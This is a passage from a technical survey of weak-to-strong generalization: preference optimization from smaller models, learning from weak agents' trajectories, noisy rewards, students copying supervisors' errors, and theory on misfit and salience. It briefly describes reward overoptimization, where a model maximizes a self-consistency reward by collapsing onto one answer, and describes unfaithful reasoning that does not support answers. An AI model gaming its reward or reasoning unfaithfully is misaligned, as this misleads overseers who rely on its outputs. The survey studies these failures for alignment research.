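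A reward model's accuracy is not enough to calculate how well a policy trained on it will perform. On the ChatGPT data, the strong student recovers only 10% of the gap in reward-model accuracy, but a policy trained on that student's rewards could recover much more or much less of the gap in policy performance.

### Preference optimization with a smaller model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without first building a reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, compared with the policy before training. The change in a model's probabilities can then serve as a reward:

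reward = b · log( probability after training / probability before training ),

where b is a constant. A response that has become more likely gets a positive reward.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used this reward to train a large model on a small one's preferences. They first aligned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model by DPO. The student, a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters, then trained on a fixed set of responses with the loss

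[ γ · log(student after / student before) − log(small model after / small model before) ]² / length.

The student thus copies the change in the small model's probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves, so it can keep abilities that the small model lacks. The constant γ sets the size of the student's target change. If training made a response e² (about 7) times more likely in the small model, then with a γ of 0.5 the student's target is to make it e⁴ (about 55) times more likely.

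The small model is a real weak supervisor, with about a fifth of the student's parameters. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. In a separate dialogue experiment, the student trained this way also did better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly with DPO. But Zhu and colleagues found DPO hard to tune, so a better-tuned DPO model might have done better. GPT-4o-mini judged the dialogue experiment, and its judgments may differ from people's.

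The method gives the student little opportunity to exploit errors because the student learns from existing responses and the loss sets a target for each one. Once the student reaches that target, making the response more likely raises the loss. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an overrated response keeps earning a high reward however common it becomes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar signal on responses that the student generates itself. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by reinforcement learning, then used the change in its probabilities to train a 7-billion-parameter one. This gave better results in less time than applying reinforcement learning directly to the larger model. The trained small model did not have to outperform its student, because only the direction of its improvement mattered. That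 direction varied during the small model's training, and some stages transferred better than others. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) uses the change in a small model to steer a larger one as it generates images, without training the larger one.

Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, were more likely to rely on simple features such as length.

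### Learning from a weaker agent's attempts

For an agent that carries out tasks, an example is a trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and what it observed after each one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses trajectories from weak agents in three simulated environments. In WebShop, an online store, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. In ScienceWorld it carries out elementary science experiments, and in AlfWorld it does household tasks.

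The weak agent was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, finetuned on expert trajectories. It attempted each training task several times, and the environment scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The researchers merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree. For example, if the agent makes the same search and opens the same product page in two attempts, but buys the product immediately in one and checks its size first in the other, the tree branches at that decision.

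Ye and colleagues trained the strong student, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was DPO on pairs of attempts that share a beginning and then diverge, one with a better result than the other. The second used Monte Carlo tree search to find a good path through the recorded attempts, which the student then imitated. At each branch, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

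average score + γ · √( log(total visits) / visits to this action ).

The second term raises the value of actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over ten visits and another scored 0.5 on its only visit. With γ = 1, their values are about 1.09 and 2.05, so the search tries the second action next.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The researchers obtained the ceiling by finetuning the strong model on expert trajectories, then using DPO to make it prefer these to its own attempts.

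| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, 7B | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, finetuned on expert trajectories | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong student, DPO on the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

By the usual formula, tree search gives a PGR of 88% on WebShop, 108% on ScienceWorld and 89% on AlfWorld. In both versions, the student also outperformed a strong model finetuned on expert trajectories alone. Ye and colleagues sometimes describe their methods as improving this expert-trained model, which suggests the student may have learned from expert demonstrations as well as the weak agent's attempts.

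Failed attempts were more useful when the researchers paired them with successful ones that began the same way. For a Llama 3 student on AlfWorld, DPO on randomly paired attempts raised the score from 59.7 to 60.4, while pairs with a shared beginning raised it to 61.9 and tree search reached 65.7. Random pairs differ in many ways, so the student cannot easily learn which difference led to the failure.

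A better weak agent also helped. On WebShop, tree search over the 7-billion-parameter agent's attempts raised the Llama 3 student's score from 60.8 to 63.7, and using a 13-billion-parameter agent's attempts raised it to 65.3. More attempts per task helped only up to a point. On ScienceWorld, the student scored 58.2 with six attempts per task and 54.9 with seven, which means much of the gain depended on choosing this number well.

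The weak agent took the actions, but the environment's scores determined which attempts counted as successes, and these scores were correct. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can learn from a weaker one's experience when the outcome is known. It doesn't test whether a strong model can learn from a supervisor who mistakes failures for successes, which is the problem people would face if they could not evaluate a superhuman agent's work.

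### Noisy and self-generated rewards

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise, and training favors solutions that get a higher reward than others in the group. The researchers then made the reward less reliable. "Weak" describes the reward here, because no weaker model acted as supervisor.

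The researchers used Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on math, science and graph problems. Each model first attempted every problem 16 times, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time. If a model's solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

#### Rewards with errors

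In one experiment, the researchers replaced the correct answer to some of the 2,048 training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. This noise is demanding because the model often gives that answer and is rewarded for it, whereas it would rarely match a random wrong answer.

Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as they did with correct rewards. Qwen models kept their gains on math and science with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models did worse on math and science once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama's training reward on math was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that the model learned wrong answers as easily as correct ones.

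A model can learn from mostly wrong rewards if the correct ones all reinforce the same methods of reasoning while the wrong ones reinforce unrelated mistakes. The Qwen models may also be resilient for another reason. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones. In such cases, training may bring out something the model learned in pretraining, whether or not the rewards are correct.

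The researchers also chose which problems to give wrong answers regardless of the problems' difficulty. A weak supervisor would make more of its mistakes on hard problems, so a policy that tolerates 70% noise here might not learn from a supervisor that is wrong 70% of the time.

#### Rewards from the policy's own answers

Another experiment used no stored answers. One version rewarded the model for being certain of its answer, and another rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Rewarding certainty led to collapse in every case. Majority voting helped only the math-specialized Qwen model, on math and science. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science at first, but collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output.

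Overoptimization explains this. If a model gives the same answer to a question 60% of the time, rewarding the majority answer teaches it to give that answer more often, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model can get a perfect reward by always giving that answer, so the reward can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

#### What the model could do before reinforcement learning

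Rahman and colleagues also trained models on correct rewards for only eight problems, to see which models would learn something general. They recorded the step at which the reward first reached 99% of its maximum.

| Model trained on eight math problems | Steps to reach 99% of maximum reward | Gain by then on the MATH-500 test, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
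| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama was the first to earn nearly the maximum reward but improved least on new problems, which would be expected if it had memorized the answers. Reaching that reward sooner did not always mean improving less, since the general Qwen model got there much sooner than the math-specialized one and gained slightly more on MATH-500.

Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration does not explain its poor results. The researchers instead point to unfaithful reasoning, in which the steps of a solution do not support its final answer. Another language model judged that many of Llama's correct answers on math came with reasoning that did not support them. Reinforcement learning rewards such solutions as much as sound ones, although their steps do not help on the next problem.

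To test whether better preparation would help, Rahman and colleagues took two copies of the base 3-billion-parameter Llama model and further pretrained one on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then finetuned both on 43,500 math problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Finally, they trained each model with reinforcement learning, using only eight problems, answers that were 70% wrong, or majority voting.

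The copy with both the extra pretraining and the full reasoning did best in all three tests. Without the extra pretraining, full reasoning helped modestly with eight problems and with majority voting, but not with mostly wrong answers. Finetuning on final solutions helped only with mostly wrong answers, and only after the extra pretraining. The standard Llama assistant of the same size did not improve in any test.

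Full reasoning also made the models' solutions more faithful, which fits the researchers' explanation. But it changed other things too, such as how the models set out their solutions, so the experiment does not show that faithfulness was the cause.

This preparation depended on good supervision, since the 43,500 examples had correct final answers and written reasoning that led to them. The rewards became unreliable only afterwards. Someone training a policy on problems that no person can solve would have to get such examples elsewhere, perhaps from easier problems, and the model's reasoning would then have to carry over to the harder ones.

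## When the student copies its supervisor's errors

Two supervisors that are each right 70% of the time can produce very different students. Suppose one makes its errors at random and labels 15 questions that depend on the same scientific idea. There is about a 95% chance that most of the 15 labels are right, so a student that learns one rule for all of them will usually learn the right one. But if the other supervisor misunderstands the idea, all 15 of its labels may be wrong, and adding more questions of the same kind reinforces the mistake.

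### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a science question dataset, in a simplified setting where they could control what the student could copy. They recorded the internal activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on each question and used these as features. Each supervisor was a linear classifier trained on 10,000 questions with only some of the features. It then gave hard labels to another 13,000 questions, and the students, also linear classifiers, trained on those labels with more of the features. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features.

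These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the errors. They still didn't agree every time, probably because they were trained on limited data with a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as each supervisor's labels. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. The errors were unrelated to the features, so the students could learn only the correct pattern.

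A third test combined the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features reached about the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's original ones.

PGR can be misleading when the labels contain random errors as well as the supervisor's own mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time, random flips reduce the labels' accuracy to 70%, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 80% has a PGR of 0.5 measured from the noisy labels, although it may not have corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes.

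More data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns first from biased source data and then from biased weak labels. In its theoretical framework, mixing the two sources generally does not lead to the correct function, however many examples there are.

Burns and colleagues also compared error patterns on several text datasets. They started from correct labels and made the same number wrong in each case, but chose the wrong ones differently:

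- at random;
- on the longest prompts, or on the shortest;
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- on the examples where the ceiling model was most confidently correct.

Students' results varied widely, even though every set of labels was as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a real supervisor's labels they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. They learned errors much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. Length is easy to detect, so a student can fit all of these labels by answering short prompts correctly and reversing its answers on long ones.

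These experiments show that the supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine what a student learns, though they don't show which pattern human errors would follow. Burns and colleagues point out that random errors are easy to overcome but very unlike the mistakes people would make when supervising a superhuman model.

### Writing the weak answer into the prompt

In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues put the weak supervisor's label in the student's prompt. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" if the label was "correct", and replaced "correct" with "incorrect" otherwise. The student could then match every hard label by copying that one word.

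The average PGR with naive finetuning was 0.002 (±0.003), compared with about 0.2 on the original prompts. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046 (±0.108), compared with about 0.8. The wide range for the confidence loss reflects large differences between tasks, and on several of them it still recovered a meaningful part of the gap.

The confidence loss probably helps little once the student's own answers are copies of its supervisor's, and a large model may learn to copy a word before the loss reaches its full weight.

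Real supervisors do not usually reveal their answers in the question. But a model that could predict those answers accurately would have a similar shortcut, and future models may be good at predicting human judgments.

### Overfitting within a single pass

Overfitting usually means a model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, often after seeing them many times. A weak-to-strong student can also overfit to its supervisor. As it learns the pattern in the supervisor's errors, its accuracy on new questions falls, even if it never sees the same example twice.

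Burns and colleagues observed this in reward modeling, where students made only one pass through the data. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the pass.

Each student's best result on the correct labels provides a measure of how much it lost by copying its supervisor's errors. On the text tasks, PGR at that best point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than when the student best matched the weak labels. In reward modeling, it was only about 5 points higher than at the end of training.

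In reward modeling, stopping training at the ideal point would have raised PGR only from about 10% to about 15%, which suggests that overfitting was not the main reason for the poor results. However, early stopping cannot remove errors that the student learned before that point, so copying the supervisor's errors may have lowered PGR by more than these figures show.

The confidence loss reduced overfitting on the text tasks. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, using correct labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training improved results by about 15 points with naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

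*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds similar behavior in a theoretical analysis of a linear convolutional network supervising a nonlinear one. With abundant data, the student corrects some wrong labels early in training, but its accuracy can fall if training continues too long. The student overfits when data is scarce, and the amount of data determines whether the overfitting is harmful.

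Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find a very large benefit for a particular kind of target function. In their networks, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the benefit can be smaller or disappear.

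### Which mistakes the student repeats

In the naive finetuning runs of Burns and colleagues, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on text, chess and reward modeling tasks. The students must therefore have copied some errors, because a student that agreed only when its supervisor was right could not agree more often than the supervisor was right.

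For yes/no questions, three scores are enough to calculate how many. Whenever student and supervisor disagree, exactly one is right, which gives

share of questions both get wrong = (1 + agreement − supervisor accuracy − student accuracy) / 2.

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student on 76%, and they agree on 80%. They are then both wrong on

(1 + 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.76) / 2 = 0.17,

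or 17% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, the student repeats 17 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, corrects 13, and gets 7 wrong that the supervisor had right.

The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where the loss worked best, the student matched the correct answers, which it had never seen, more often than it matched the supervisor whose labels it had trained on.

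Larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, and agreement fell most on the examples the supervisors got wrong. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty learning a smaller model's errors from limited data. They note a similar earlier finding in distillation, where a model trained to reproduce another's outputs often fails to match them closely even when it is large enough to do so.

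This helps explain why PGR rose with student size on the text tasks, though not in chess, where rejecting a bad move does not guarantee finding a good one.

### When disagreement guarantees improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The result applies to tasks with numerical answers and squared-error loss.

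Let g be the correct function, w the supervisor's and s the trained student's. Write d(a, b) for the average squared difference between two functions. The supervisor's error is then d(w, g), the student's error is d(s, g), and d(s, w) is what Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. Let V be the set of all functions that the student could learn. The proof needs three assumptions:

- V is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V.
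- V contains the correct function g.
- Training finds the function in V that is closest to w. This function is the projection of w onto V.

The set is convex if, for example, the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a final linear layer.

Now move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the correct function, to s + t(g − s). This new function is also in V, because V is convex. Its squared distance from the supervisor is

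d(s, w) + 2t · E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t² · d(s, g),

where E is the average over examples. No function in V is closer to w than s is, so this distance can't be smaller than d(s, w). Subtracting d(s, w) and dividing by t gives

2 · E[(g − s)(s − w)] + t · d(s, g) ≥ 0.

This holds however small t is, so E[(g − s)(s − w)] can't be negative. The supervisor's error contains the same average:

d(w, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, w) + 2 · E[(g − s)(s − w)].

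Since the last term is zero or positive, leaving it out gives the theorem:

d(s, g) ≤ d(w, g) − d(s, w).

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. The supervisor w, the student s and the target function g form a triangle whose angle at s is at least 90 degrees, so the side from w to g is the longest.

The theorem also describes when a student gains nothing. If V contains the supervisor's function w, the closest function in V is w itself, so the student copies the supervisor and the misfit is zero. This matches the SciQ experiment, in which students could use all of their supervisors' features and hardly outperformed the supervisors.

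In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit. They also tried to predict properties of molecules, using eight small supervisors of different sizes for the same strong model. On a dataset of lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fats, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error correctly identified the best student. But all eight students' errors exceeded the limits that the theorem would set if its assumptions held exactly. The best student's error was 1.07, and its limit was 0.90. Choosing a student this way also requires some correct labels to estimate each supervisor's true error.

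Disagreement can also be a bad sign. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles, giving the supervisor the better representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when both networks had little pretraining data, because the larger one then learned a worse representation than the smaller one.

### Where the assumptions fail

A real student usually can't represent the correct function exactly. Charikar and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by adding a term proportional to the square root of the best error the student could achieve. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the added term could cancel most of the 0.12 improvement in the earlier example. A limited number of weak labels adds another term, and halving that term takes 16 times as many labels.

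Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which the supervisor's predictions are the same, and so are the student's, with a misfit of 1 between supervisor and student. The correct function differs between the worlds, and the student can't fully represent it. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two worlds, yet the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other.

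Convexity fails too when researchers finetune all of a network's weights, because a single network of the same size generally cannot compute the average of two networks' outputs. It also fails for definite yes/no answers, because there is no answer halfway between "yes" and "no". In the earlier example, the supervisor was wrong on 30% of questions and the student disagreed with it on 20%. The theorem, applied directly to these figures, would limit the student's error to 10%, but the student was wrong on 24%. The limit would hold only if the student were right every time it disagreed.

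Finetuning also rarely finds the function closest to the supervisor's. A very large student that did find it would probably reproduce most of a small supervisor's answers, so the misfit between them would be nearly zero.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to classification with cross-entropy. A standard classifier's outputs do not form a convex set, so their student averages the probabilities from k separate classifiers on top of one fixed representation. This leaves an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The student also has to minimize the KL divergence from its predictions to the weak labels, which is the reverse of the direction used in the ordinary loss.

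The researchers tested the method on four text datasets, with the smallest released GPT-2 model as the supervisor and three larger versions as students. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, contrary to the theorem. This seems to be mainly because even students trained on correct labels could not represent the task exactly. When the researchers measured error against the best strong model's predictions instead of the correct labels, misfit and improvement matched much more closely.

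Even where this theorem applies, it guarantees only a lower loss. A student can lower its loss without changing its accuracy by becoming less confident in the same wrong answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that does not require convexity.

### Errors from spurious correlations

Some error patterns come from the data rather than from the supervisor's limited ability. In Waterbirds, an image dataset, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A supervisor trained on these images may rely on the background and mislabel waterbirds on land. It has then learned a spurious correlation, because the background usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it.

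Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study how this affects the student. In their theory, the outcome depends on the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data, ℓ, and in the data it labels for the student, u. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and there are plenty of weak labels. If half the test examples are exceptions, then apart from a common factor,

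supervisor's error = p + m(0.5 − ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + m(u − ℓ)².

Here p is larger when the supervisor represents the background in a more complicated way, and m is larger when exceptions differ more from typical examples.

Suppose p is 3, m is 30, and 40% of the supervisor's training examples are exceptions. The supervisor's error is 3 + 30 × 0.01 = 3.3. If the student's data also contains 40% exceptions, the student's error is 1. If it contains 10%, the student's error is 1 + 30 × 0.09 = 3.7, which is worse than the supervisor's. The supervisor and its test accuracy are the same in both cases, and only the examples it labeled for the student differ.

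Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with up to ten pairs of pretrained models, training only the final classifier. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, the student's improvement grew as its own data became more balanced. Students also improved on a supervisor trained on data with few exceptions if their own data had equally few, but the improvement shrank as the researchers added more exceptions to the students' data. Balancing the student's data is therefore not a reliable remedy if the supervisor was trained on unbalanced data, because it adds examples that the supervisor is likely to mislabel.

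Their proposed remedy is to train the student on weak labels as usual, then retrain it on the examples where it is most confident. The second stage uses the generalized cross-entropy loss,

loss = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is now the probability that the student gives to the weak label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the student gives the weak label a probability of only 0.01. Ordinary cross-entropy is then 4.6, whereas this loss is about 1.4 if q is 0.7. A wrong label that the student confidently rejects therefore affects it less.

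This raised average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement was about 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21%. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on text without success, but had not combined it with this selection of examples. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data was balanced, selecting examples helped more than changing the loss. The selection tended to remove exceptions, which brought the student's data closer to the data its supervisor had learned from.

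## Which task features predict success

A student is less likely to copy its supervisor's errors if pretraining has already taught it much of the task. Burns and colleagues call such a task salient, meaning that the student already represents the relevant concept so clearly that a little training is enough to bring it out.

Explaining success by salience is circular if the only evidence of salience is that weak labels worked. If students learn to judge sentiment well from weak labels, calling sentiment "salient" only renames that result and doesn't help predict the result on the next task. A useful measure of salience has to come from the strong model before it is trained on weak labels. Burns and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open questions.

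### Measuring salience with prompts and probes

One possible measure is how well a model does a task when only prompted. On seven of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues compared prompting with instructions alone, prompting with instructions and five correctly answered examples, and finetuning on correct labels. Prompted models did poorly at most sizes but improved sharply with scale. For the largest models, prompting with five examples rivaled finetuning on many of the tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much science or reading comprehension, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

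The researchers then prompted the students with the weak supervisor's answers to the five examples. This worked less well than prompting with correct answers, but for the largest students it matched or beat naive finetuning on a full set of weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss was still generally better. If five weak labels can do about as much as a full set, a large model may mainly use the labels to identify the task. But Burns and colleagues suspect that similar questions in the pretraining data help prompting more than finetuning, so the prompting results may overstate how salient the tasks are.

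Another measure is the accuracy of a linear probe on the internal activations of the unchanged model. If a probe can find the correct answers, the model represents them in a simple form. Burns and colleagues compared three procedures on some of the text tasks and report these average accuracies:

- 72% for a probe that they fitted to the base model with correct labels;
- 78% for a probe that they fitted with correct labels after finetuning the model on weak labels;
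- 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels.

Finetuning on weak labels therefore closed 6 points of the 10-point gap between the first probe and full finetuning. Although some of those labels were wrong, training on them made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of the naively finetuned student's own answers, so the student's activations contained information about the correct answers that its own answers didn't reflect. However, reaching 78% also required correct labels to fit the probe.

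Comparing tasks also requires adjusting for difficulty, since a hard task lowers the scores of both the probe and the ceiling. One way to adjust is to calculate how much of the gap between guessing and full finetuning the probe covers. Guessing scores 50% on these tasks, so the first probe covers 22 of the 32 points, or 69%. If salience explains success, PGR should be higher on tasks where the probe covers a larger share of the gap, but the published averages aren't enough to check this.

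### How much pretraining a student needs

Yao and colleagues studied salience by varying the amount of pretraining. In their theory, each input x is a list of d random numbers that vary more along one direction, v, than along any other. The correct answer, f(v*·x), depends on the input only through a second direction, v*, so learning the task means finding v*. Principal component analysis, which finds v, stands in for pretraining. It gives the student a good start if v is close to v*, and this closeness represents salience.

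The researchers assume that f has no linear or quadratic trend that could guide a student starting from scratch. When d is large, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to v*, and the student makes no real progress even with correct labels if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. For a pretrained student to succeed, v must stand out from the noise and lie close enough to v*, the supervisor's bias must be small, and the training steps must not be too large. The student's expected squared distance from v* after T steps is then at most

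(1 − c)^T · D₀ + [1 − (1 − c)^T] · D∞,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. D₀ depends on how close the student has to start, D∞ depends on the step size and the supervisor's bias, and c is a small positive number. As training continues, the weight shifts from D₀ to the smaller D∞.

For three example functions, the proof covers only students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of v*. In simulations, students could start up to about 50 degrees away. The theory therefore explains why pretraining might be necessary, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much is enough.

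Yao and colleagues also trained students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied 4,000 weak labels, on one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Students from early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did, and their accuracy eventually leveled off. The task and supervisor stayed the same, so this is good evidence that pretraining matters for learning preferences from weak labels.

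The researchers then compared two ways of predicting a student's accuracy from its checkpoint, the accuracy of a linear probe and the ordinary evaluation loss. They measured each by R², the share of variation in student accuracy that it accounts for. For Pythia, the probe's R² was 0.66 on helpfulness and 0.90 on harmlessness, compared with 0.37 and 0.26 for the loss. For OLMo, the probe did better on harmlessness (0.56 against 0.35) but not on helpfulness (0.44 against 0.45).

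These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The probe comparison uses the first 50 checkpoints, when many of a model's abilities improve together. Yao and colleagues describe scoring their students through a linear layer on a frozen model. If only that layer learned from the weak labels, the student was almost the same kind of classifier as the probe, and their performance would be expected to rise together. Predicting which tasks will succeed would also require a measure that works across many tasks, but this comparison covers two similar ones.

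#### Knowing roughly where to look

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the student more specific prior knowledge. Their theory is about reward models, and the true reward is a sum of separate parts:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x).

Each part depends on the input through one direction θ and might represent one quality of a good response, such as accuracy or politeness. The strong model doesn't start with these directions, but for each one it has a smaller space of s dimensions that contains it. The weak supervisor specializes in a single part and has almost learned its direction.

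Unlike in the usual training procedure, the strong student generates the inputs, nearly all from the relevant smaller space, and a nonlinear function transforms the supervisor's scores before the student trains on them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can then find the target direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. The student also keeps what it had learned about the other parts if it devotes enough neurons to them. Ordinary finetuning, with correct scores and inputs from every direction, can overwrite parts whose directions resemble the target's.

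The test used synthetic data with 1,024 input dimensions, subspaces of 128 dimensions and two overlapping parts. After 10,000 steps on weak scores, target neurons with a favorable start had an alignment with the target direction of about 0.95 out of 1, and neurons for the other part kept their own direction. With ordinary finetuning, the target neurons still hadn't converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other part had drifted toward the target. The two procedures also used different inputs and transformed the scores differently, so these results don't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

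The theorem also does not show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task. The student's guaranteed error can't fall below a limit that includes the supervisor's error. Awano and Suzuki count the result as a success because the student learns the target while keeping other knowledge that its supervisor lacks. PGR measures only the target task, so the theorem can't explain why PGR is high or low.

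Generative finetuning helped OpenAI's reward models, possibly because training on the text of responses concentrated the model on the relevant kind of input. Awano and Suzuki warn that this training could also pull neurons for other tasks toward the target and make forgetting more likely.

### Using weak labels only where they are needed

Prompts and probes measure how well a model knows a task as a whole. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead estimate the probability that the strong model knows the answer to each question, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They had the strong model answer science questions from the ARC dataset, checked its answers against the correct ones, and trained a classifier to predict which questions it would get right.

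On the text task SciQ, P(IK) was 99.6% for an example asking whether cancer results when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, and 13.4% for one asking whether nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain to form "acid snow".

When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on a blend of the weak label (90%) and an average of the labels in the same batch that gives similar examples more weight (10%). The table gives PGR for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters.

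| Supervisor | Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Naive finetuning | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| GPT-2 | Selective labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen 1.8B | Naive finetuning | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen 1.8B | Confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen 1.8B | Selective labels | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The selective method did best in every case, but it also used correct answers from ARC. To check how much this helped, Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student with the Qwen supervisor, while still using every weak label. PGR rose to 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. These increases are about three-quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training rather than from choosing between labels.

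The results for naive finetuning are more useful for finding what predicts success. PGR ranged from 4% to 46% across the three datasets, even though GPT-2 supervisors scored 65% to 67% on all of them, the ceilings were 90% to 93%, and the student, loss and number of passes through the data were the same. This range is about as wide as the difference between text classification and reward modeling in OpenAI's study, although all three tasks here are yes/no text questions.

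Salience could explain this range. Lang and colleagues trained the P(IK) classifier on each dataset separately, and it separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 92% on SciQ, 88% on CosmosQA and 85% on BoolQ (50% is chance). PGR follows the same order with both supervisors. But three datasets would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the AUROC scores measure how well the classifier identifies the questions the model can answer, which is not quite the same as how many it can answer.

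P(IK) is also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. The classifier trained on ARC had an AUROC of 89% on SciQ but 48% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. That is slightly worse than guessing, although Lang and colleagues include math among the areas to which P(IK) generalizes. A student that used this classifier for math would choose almost at random between its own answers and the weak labels.

### Comparing the four settings

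The table compares the settings on salience, here called prior knowledge, and six other features that might affect how well weak supervision works.

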